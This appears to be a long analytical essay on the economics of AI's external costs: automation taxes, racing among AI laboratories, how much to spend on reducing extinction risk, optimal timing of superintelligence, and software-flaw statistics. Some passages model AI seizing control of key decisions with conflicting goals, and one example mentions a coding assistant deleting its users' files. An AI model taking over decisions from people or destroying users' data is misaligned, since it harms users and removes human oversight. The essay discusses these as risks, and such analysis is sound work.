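A US employer pays 7.65 percent of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, which adds $4,590 to the cost of employing a worker who earns $60,000. Faivre and Cen point out that the employer pays no such tax on AI. An AI system that costs $62,000 is therefore cheaper than the worker, even though it costs more than her wage.

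Whether this wastes anything depends on what she does next. If she moves straight to another job at the same pay, the new employer pays the tax and the government loses no revenue. If she stays out of work, the government loses $9,180 a year in payroll taxes, including her own share, plus her income tax, and it may have to pay her benefits. Other taxpayers then bear part of the cost of the decision.

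The economist Daron Acemoglu has long argued that distortions like this one lead firms to replace workers too often. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that moving from the US taxes of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on capital and labor would raise employment by about 4 percent. The worst cases are machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. A self-checkout till that saves a shop $1,000 a year can eliminate a $30,000 job, and the $1,000 saved creates little new demand for workers elsewhere.

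Wages can cause the same bias without any tax. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union or because the employer wants to keep good staff. These jobs offer the largest savings, so firms automate them first. But this extra pay is a transfer from the employer to the worker, so ending it saves society nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that losses of this kind offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from US automation between 1980 and 2016. If AI followed the same pattern, much of what companies report as savings would be no gain to the country. The estimate covers earlier machines and software, though, and AI may replace a different mix of jobs or raise productivity much more.

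The tax bias is hard to correct. Faivre and Cen note that a general tax on corporate profits would also fall on profits that have nothing to do with AI. They suggest taxing companies' use of AI. Because a tax only on models bought from outside suppliers would give large firms a reason to build their own, Faivre and Cen would also tax data centers. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, at a rate that would start low and rise with experience. He would also give companies a tax credit for training workers. Companies could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker remained employed, even at another firm.

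A token tax is a crude substitute for a tax on replacing workers. A nurse who uses AI to treat more patients may consume as many tokens as a system that replaces a clerk. Cutting payroll taxes would remove the tax system's bias against employing people without taxing the nurse's use of AI, but the government would have to raise the money elsewhere.

### When AI raises the demand for workers

The nurse's case matters because all these arguments for a tax assume that AI mostly replaces people. Acemoglu and colleagues hope to steer research toward AI that makes workers more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, replies that the effect on jobs depends on the economy, not the technology. Suppose ten programmers write ten apps a year and AI doubles their output. If lower prices raise sales to 30 apps, the company needs 15 programmers, five more than before. If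 sales reach only 12, it needs six.

The layoff trap model allows for too little automation as well as too much. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, automation adds to demand, but most of the benefit goes to rival firms, so each company automates too little and the correct policy is a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

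Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, are much less willing to assume one outcome. They extend a leading model of automation and find that a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large welfare losses if AI turns out to complement them, and that a subsidy designed for AI that complements workers also causes large losses if AI replaces them.

The ten-firm example shows how such a mistake could arise. Suppose displaced workers end up earning 20 percent more than before. Without a tax, firms would automate 51 percent of tasks, but the best share would be 60 percent. The $27 tax would cut the automated share to 24 percent and reduce joint profits by about $6.10 per task, even if the government returned the revenue. When AI does replace workers, the same tax raises joint profits by about $3.65 per task. The tax therefore raises expected joint profits only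 if the chance of the harmful outcome is above roughly 62 percent. At even odds, the best fixed tax would be $9, with an expected gain of only about 40 cents per task.

Choi and Connell propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare in both cases. To implement it, they would first equalize the taxes on capital and labor, then introduce a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would tie the rate to real wages or to unemployment caused by AI, and the rate could be negative.

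Equalizing the taxes is easier to support, because it removes a bias without requiring a forecast. The changing rate needs a reliable signal, and real wages are a poor one because they also fall when energy prices jump, which taxing AI would not fix. Unemployment caused by AI would be a better signal, but someone would have to separate it from other unemployment quickly enough for the rate to change before the damage is done.

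## The view that catastrophic risk outweighs every other effect

An economy can recover from pollution, layoffs and even a severe pandemic, but not from human extinction. People who hold this view therefore think even a small chance of extinction from AI matters more than AI's effects on air, bills and jobs. They argue that companies take more of this risk than they should, and that reducing it is worth a great deal of money.

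### Why developers bear so little of the risk

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a powerful model before it finishes testing, and that this adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, which leaves it an expected gain of $4 billion. Counting the lives of its 10,000 employees at $10 million each would add only $100 million to the expected loss. The expected loss to the US population is 340,000 deaths, or $3.4 trillion at the same value per life, and people in other countries bear further losses.

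A Pigouvian tax of $3.4 trillion would stop the release, but the government would have to charge it in advance, because no one would be left to award or receive damages after extinction. The government would also have to know that the added risk was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

Preventing extinction is also a public good. Suppose $1 billion of safety research cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $8 billion to the world, but only about $340 million to the United States and $27 million to Australia. Neither country would pay for the research on its own, even though the benefit to the world is eight times the cost.

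Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, made this argument to a general audience in the 2026 Giblin Lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that countries have reason to let others pay for prevention, and that future people, who may have the most to lose, cannot vote, bargain or sue. He also argues that markets reward dangerous capabilities more than defenses against them, because a company can sell a more capable model, but much of the benefit of better safety methods goes to its rivals and the public.

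Governments have weak incentives too. They know that about 1 in 300 houses catches fire each year, so they can work out how many firefighters to hire, but they have no such record for extinction. A minister who prevents a disaster also has nothing to show for it, whereas voters can see a response to a crisis. Leigh proposes judging new technologies by their effect on the chance of extinction as well as on output and jobs, and putting more money into testing, monitoring and research on controlling AI.

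### How one company's haste affects the rest

Competition adds another external cost. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on Askell and colleagues, a company that cuts its testing to stay ahead puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. They can all end up in the same relative positions as before, with less safety than any of them wanted.

Developers may keep racing even though a catastrophe would kill them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, and finds that raising the risk does not halt the race. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, described a typical laboratory's reasoning to Gilson (2026), who writes for the university's business school: "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." Each laboratory may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals,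 which gives it a reason to stay ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that competitive pressure makes people take risks. Participants, matched in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. However, company executives face far larger stakes than people in an experiment, as well as regulators and public scrutiny.

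Competition can also encourage safety. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose customers, so its maker has good reason to fix it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. A customer can't tell which of two assistants is less likely to contribute to a disaster that has never happened.

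Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could speed up development. The model has three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it delays profits and can cost a laboratory its lead. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger:

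danger that a month must remove = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The formula multiplies r by N because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second term is the value of a head start. In it, κ, set at 0.075 a month, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π, set at one half, is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term comes to 0.75 percent and the second to 7.5 percent, so a month's delay by one laboratory alone must lower the cumulative danger by about 8.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If all three laboratories had to slow down together, none would lose ground, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger by only 0.25 points.

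In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the chance falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about 27 percent of the reduction under the common limit.

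The figures of 75 percent and 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition to make the model reproduce the assumed speed. The results therefore describe what a common limit could achieve if the scenario is right, but they are not evidence for the scenario. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe under racing, the common limit lowers that chance to about 4 percent. This limit maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, which excludes the deaths of other people and the benefits to customers, so the best pace for society could be slower or faster.

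Gan's model gives reason to doubt voluntary agreements that do not address the speed of AI development. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. If the laboratories in Gan's model raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The drop is not larger partly because the laboratories also shift more computing from customers to research and develop AI faster.

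### How much Jones would spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by Charles Jones, gives the best-known estimate of what society should pay. It starts from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than US GDP per head of about $85,000. Because the $100,000 covers the rest of a person's life, Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years before the risk might materialize, which gives roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes.

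In the model, a person divides income between consumption and safety, and a single extinction risk arrives at the end of the period. The best division satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side compares safety spending with consumption.
- η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
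- δ is the risk of extinction.
- v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180.

For a rough minimum, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent. The calculation leaves out any value people place on future generations.

The full model needs an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it, and so on. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows how this percentage changes when one assumption changes at a time.

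| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
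| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 percent | 0.57 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent | 0.78 percent |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 percent | 0.62 percent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

Spending is not always worthwhile. By Jones's approximate test, the best amount is zero when the following product is below 1:

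share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years until the risk arrives × willingness to pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of GDP

The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, or 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. In both of those cases, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. This average is confused in some summaries with the baseline result, which is 15.8 percent. Leigh's lecture gives "above 8 per cent" as the baseline result, and the conclusion of Jones's paper gives "more than 8%" alongside assumptions that match the baseline.

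### A problem with the units

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 a person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model expresses the value of life in years of consumption but treats the ten-year period as a single unit of income, so it effectively compares the full benefit with one year of a ten-year cost. If the full cost were included, the first dollar spent in the baseline would prevent only about 40 cents' worth of expected deaths, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulation average would also fall.

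The rough sum of 1.8 percent of one year's consumption has the same problem but still supports substantial spending. It comes to about $1,000 a person in total. Spread over ten years, that would be $34 billion a year for the United States.

### Whether safety spending would work

Any such estimate depends on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody knows. Jones has no data on this and tries values from no effect to nearly eliminating the removable risk. That range excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk, for example because safety research makes models more useful and so speeds up the race.

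One approach is to calculate how effective the spending would have to be. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion, every year for a decade would cost $3.1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. That is about a tenth of an initial risk of 1 percent, which is a lot to expect from a field without a proven method, but only about a hundredth of an initial risk of 10 percent.

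Smaller programs need to achieve much less. Spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million, and the first billion probably does more good than the thousandth because researchers can start with the most promising ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and about 400 people worked on the problem in 2022. The field has grown since then, but these figures suggest spending was far below even the $34 billion a year in the rough sum. The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 16 percent of GDP.

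In the interview with Gilson, Jones suggests paying for safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Such a tax could also slow the AI race a little. But it would fall equally on a dangerous experiment and a harmless chatbot, so it would work better as a source of revenue than as a charge for risk.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. If AI poses at least as large a risk, as many experts believe, a similar sacrifice might make sense.

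The comparison is loose. The pandemic was already killing people, and staying at home clearly reduced infections, whereas AI safety spending would try to prevent a disaster that may never happen, using methods that may not work. The economic loss was also brief and partly reflected people's own fear of infection. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 percent is the right amount.

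None of this affects the $100,000 figure, which comes from the value of a statistical life. The pandemic shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are at stake, but it is not evidence of what AI safety research can achieve, which is the weakest part of the estimate.

### When it would be better not to build transformative AI

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner ask whether society should want it at all. They divide the future into stages, each with its own probability:

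- p₁: transformative AI arrives.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer intervene.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is then:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every stage has a 50 percent chance, the total is about 19 percent. If transformative AI never arrives, the economy grows at about its usual rate. If it arrives but people stay in control, growth is faster, but human decisions still limit it. If it takes over and its goals remain good, output might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. The fastest growth and the danger therefore both depend on people giving up control. This is a strong assumption, and much of the dilemma disappears if people can get most of the benefits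 while keeping the final say.

Growiec and Prettner then compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with a gamble on 30 percent. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, society should take the gamble only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction is certain to come eventually, society should build transformative AI only if extinction is at least 379 years away. If the danger keeps rising as people get richer, society should never build it.

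The 1-in-100,000 threshold depends heavily on how much extra wealth improves a life. In the realistic case, well-being follows this formula:

well-being = 1 − 1 / C

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Well-being can never exceed 1, so someone already far above the minimum gains almost nothing from further growth. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean that a person who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formula would allow a risk of about 1 percent, roughly a thousand times the risk it allows with a $1 minimum. The conclusion that only an almost perfectly safe technology is worth building is therefore much less well supported than it seems.

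If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are, society should accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 percent growth. Few people would agree to that. Yet under the same assumption, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk. Such a large sacrifice is possible because the economy grows by 30 percent a year, so after about seven years they would be consuming as much as they do today.

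Growiec and Prettner observe that a few company leaders may make this choice for everyone. Those leaders have succeeded partly by taking risks, so they may be less cautious than most people, and competition may push them to go ahead even when they have doubts. However, the thresholds count only gains in consumption. If AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, people might reasonably accept more risk.

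## The view that health gains make delay the larger cost

Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and aging. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year's delay in building it would mean 31 million more deaths. People who hold this view regard the dying as the largest group that decisions about AI affect, and the usual accounts leave them out. Muller's estimate includes deaths caused by data centers, and Jones's estimate of safety spending includes deaths from a catastrophe, but no official record attributes a death to the late arrival of a cure.

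The benefit of a cure goes to the patient who buys it, so the cure alone is no reason to subsidize AI. But a delay takes the cure away from people who had no part in the decision to delay. If developers keep about 2 percent of the value of what they invent, as Nordhaus found for past innovations, they ignore most of the harm a delay does to patients, just as they ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. They could therefore be too cautious or too hasty.

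### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of large health gains comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after it is developed, which Amodei thought could be as early as 2026. Amodei calls these predictions guesses and says they could easily be wrong.

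Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists learned of the bacterial immune system behind it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of good ideas limits the pace of such discoveries, AI that does the work of many brilliant biologists could make them at least ten times as fast. Amodei doubts that it could make them a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

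Clinical trials are slow too, but Amodei blames much of this on drugs that barely work, since only a large study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. Amodei expects cancer deaths to fall by 95 percent or more, Alzheimer's disease to be prevented, and the human lifespan to double to about 150 years.

CRISPR is a favorable example for this argument because the missing step was an idea. Other discoveries had to wait for better instruments or data. Anti-aging drugs also fit the argument poorly because their full effect takes decades to appear. Amodei accepts this and hopes researchers will find early signs in the body that reliably show whether such a drug is working.

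In January 2026, Amodei published a second essay, which *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a warning about AI's imminent risks. He repeated the medical forecast that September (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). He went further in a November video for investors in Anthropic's share sale, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years.

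EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the timeline in the 2024 essay depended on powerful AI arriving first and set different goals for the four diseases. The goal for heart disease, for example, was only better treatment. The predicted date has hardly changed, since the essay's most aggressive timeline already put these results between 2031 and 2036. But the claim is now less conditional, and Amodei made it to people deciding whether to buy shares. Pharmaceutical executives and medical experts quoted in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reply that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval.

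### How much risk longer lives could justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his main model, AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

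| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

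The middle row is the easiest to work through. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, well-being in any year is then 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, and it could never exceed 7 even if consumption were unlimited. Adding up the well-being of everyone alive in each future year, with a discount rate of 1 percent after allowing for births, gives:

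total well-being = 7 / (1% + death rate) − 1 / (1% + death rate + growth rate)

- Without AI: 7 / 2% − 1 / 4% = 325
- With 10 percent growth: 7 / 2% − 1 / 12% = 342
- With 10 percent growth and half the death rate: 7 / 1.5% − 1 / 11.5% = 458

Society should accept the gamble as long as the chance of survival multiplied by the new total exceeds 325. That allows a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth alone and up to 29 percent if people also live longer. Faster growth adds little because people are already close to the maximum well-being possible in any one year. Longer lives add years, which do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

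Growiec and Prettner get a far stricter limit than Jones from a formula of the same form because they assume a much lower minimum consumption needed to survive. Jones's figures imply a minimum of one seventh of today's consumption. Jones's version is more believable because it matches what people pay to reduce their own risk of death.

In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total risk of 33 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, society should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not run the AI at all under either assumption. A year of life is worth six times annual consumption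 in the model, so a 2 percent risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, more than the 10 percent gained.

Doubling life expectancy is a large benefit to assume. In the middle row, cutting the death rate by one tenth would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to about 10 percent, well below the 29 percent for a doubling of life expectancy. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, so anyone who considers extinction worse would accept less risk.

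### Bostrom's recommended delays

Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about extinction, counts only the interests of people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A choice between building it now and never building it would then favor building it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent:

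(1 − risk) × 1,400 years > 40 years

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A third option is to wait, which gives safety research time to lower the risk, but some people will die before the benefits arrive. The waits shown here, in years, come from the main table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and maximize the expected remaining years of life.

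| Yearly cut in the risk | 1% risk today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never launch |
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.9 | 58.1 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| 10 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 90 percent | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
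| 99 percent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This table has 31.4 years, the value Bostrom's formula gives, where the published table has 14.3, which seems to be a copying error. The yearly cuts are relative, so a 10 percent cut lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

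Bostrom then adds a 3 percent discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life and some reluctance to gamble with one's lifespan. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait becomes 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20 percent and 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. The risk remaining at launch would be 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly but pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

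### When a year's delay breaks even

The worldwide death count allows a simpler calculation. For people now alive, a year's delay saves as many lives as it costs when:

yearly deaths × share that AI could prevent = people now alive × cut in extinction risk

If 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year and AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay must cut the chance of extinction by 0.39 percentage points, or about 1 in 260, to break even in expected lives. The last column below counts years of life instead of lives, assuming that AI would give each person it saves ten more years and that extinction would take 40 years from the average person.

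| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives that a year's delay costs | Cut in risk needed, counting lives | Cut in risk needed, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 million | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |
| 50 percent | 31 million | 0.39 points | 0.10 points |
| 100 percent | 62 million | 0.78 points | 0.19 points |

The shares are assumptions, and clinical evidence will have to show which is most accurate. Whether 0.39 points is a lot depends on the starting risk. A year of safety work has to remove only about a twenty-fifth of the risk if it starts at 10 percent, but more than a third if it starts at 1 percent.

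The death count also shows that Bostrom's table overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Because people have 40 years left on average, the formula assumes that one in 40 of them, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The world's population is young, so most people alive today will die later than the formula assumes.

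If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.78 percent raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age. At a starting risk of 5 percent, the best choice under the formula is still to launch at once. The case for hurrying is reasonable if the risk is low, but much weaker than the table suggests if the risk is around 20 percent.

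### Whether a delay would make AI safer

Jones's limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones accepts that waiting may be better while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's model allows for such pauses, and after a 2025 fix to an error in the code, pausing came out ahead in some of its results.

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a common limit on research cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 16 percentage points for each year of delay. That is 20 times the reduction needed to justify the delay, even if AI could prevent every death. The model assumes a very high starting risk, but a far smaller reduction would still justify the delay.

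A real pause might work much less well than the one in the model. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries or to secret military programs. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause for safety work, using part of its lead, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But such leads last only a few months, and in Gan's model a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common limit would.

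### Whether medicine needs the riskiest systems

A delay causes fewer deaths if safer AI can deliver the same cures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists and cannot seize control from humans. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle but expects most of the gain to come from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and inventing methods. The amount of medical progress lost to a delay depends largely on whether he is right.

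Suppose specialized medical AI halved the death rate without any risk of extinction. By Jones's formula, the acceptable risk for a more general system that then raised growth to 10 percent would be about 4 percent in the middle row of Jones's table. Most of the 29 percent was acceptable only in exchange for longer lives, which people would already have.

Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for aging would justify a longer wait. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall sharply before launch. But Bostrom thinks this is unlikely to happen quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. In Bostrom's model, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched, but the same obstacles would slow the treatments it designs.

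### Who would have to agree

A few companies could take this gamble for everyone, whereas patients choose their own surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the model does assume that people care mainly about the length and quality of their own lives, when many also want their children to do well and humanity to continue.

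In a reply to similar criticism below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that counting only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view. He adds that studying the trade-off can inform the choice without settling who should make it.

People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, so no date would suit everyone. The survivors of a year's delay can still go ahead, but nobody can reverse an extinction. A majority vote would do little to protect those with the most to lose from waiting, because the 62 million people who die in a year are less than 1 percent of the world's population.

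## Whether AI makes other people more or less secure

The view that AI's external costs are ordinary depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to, because both sides can use the same tools. The 2026 figures on software flaws and repairs allow a first test of this. The evidence on fraud is weaker, and there is hardly any on military uses.

### Why people spend too little on security

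Suppose a clinic could spend $40,000 a year on better security and cut its yearly chance of a data breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the clinic $1 million and its patients $5 million. The spending would save the clinic only $10,000 a year on average, so the clinic does not make it, even though it would save the clinic and its patients $60,000 combined.

Moore and Anderson (2011) write in their survey of the economics of information security that systems tend to fail when the person who protects them is not the one who suffers from a failure. Hospital directors and insurers buy medical record systems, and their interest in controlling costs can conflict with patients' interest in privacy. Banks save money on branches when customers bank online, even if the customers bear part of the resulting fraud. Criminals can also use an insecure computer to attack other people's computers.

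A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever acts first. Suppose 100,000 organizations run a program with an undiscovered flaw, and an attack would cost each victim $10,000. If there is a 2 percent chance that criminals find the flaw first and attack half of the organizations, the expected loss is $100 per organization, or $10 million in total. Now suppose an AI tool finds the flaw, and the program's makers publish a fix. The 90 percent of organizations that install it are safe, but criminals can learn about the flaw from the fix and attack the rest. If there is a 1.4 percent chance that they attack all of the remaining organizations, the expected loss for each of these rises to $140, while the total falls to $1.4 million.

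Society gains $8.6 million, but each organization that did not install the repair is $40 worse off. Many of these organizations are likely to be places with few technicians, such as schools and small hospitals. If the chance of an attack after publication were above 10 percent, the discovery would do more harm than good. If criminals had used the tool first, they could have done $500 million of damage.

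### Twice as many known flaws

By mid-November 2026, CVE, the main public catalog of software flaws, had added more than 100,000 entries that year, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

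The share of published flaws that attackers use has not risen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the number published, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, and the share was still about 1.4 percent in November.

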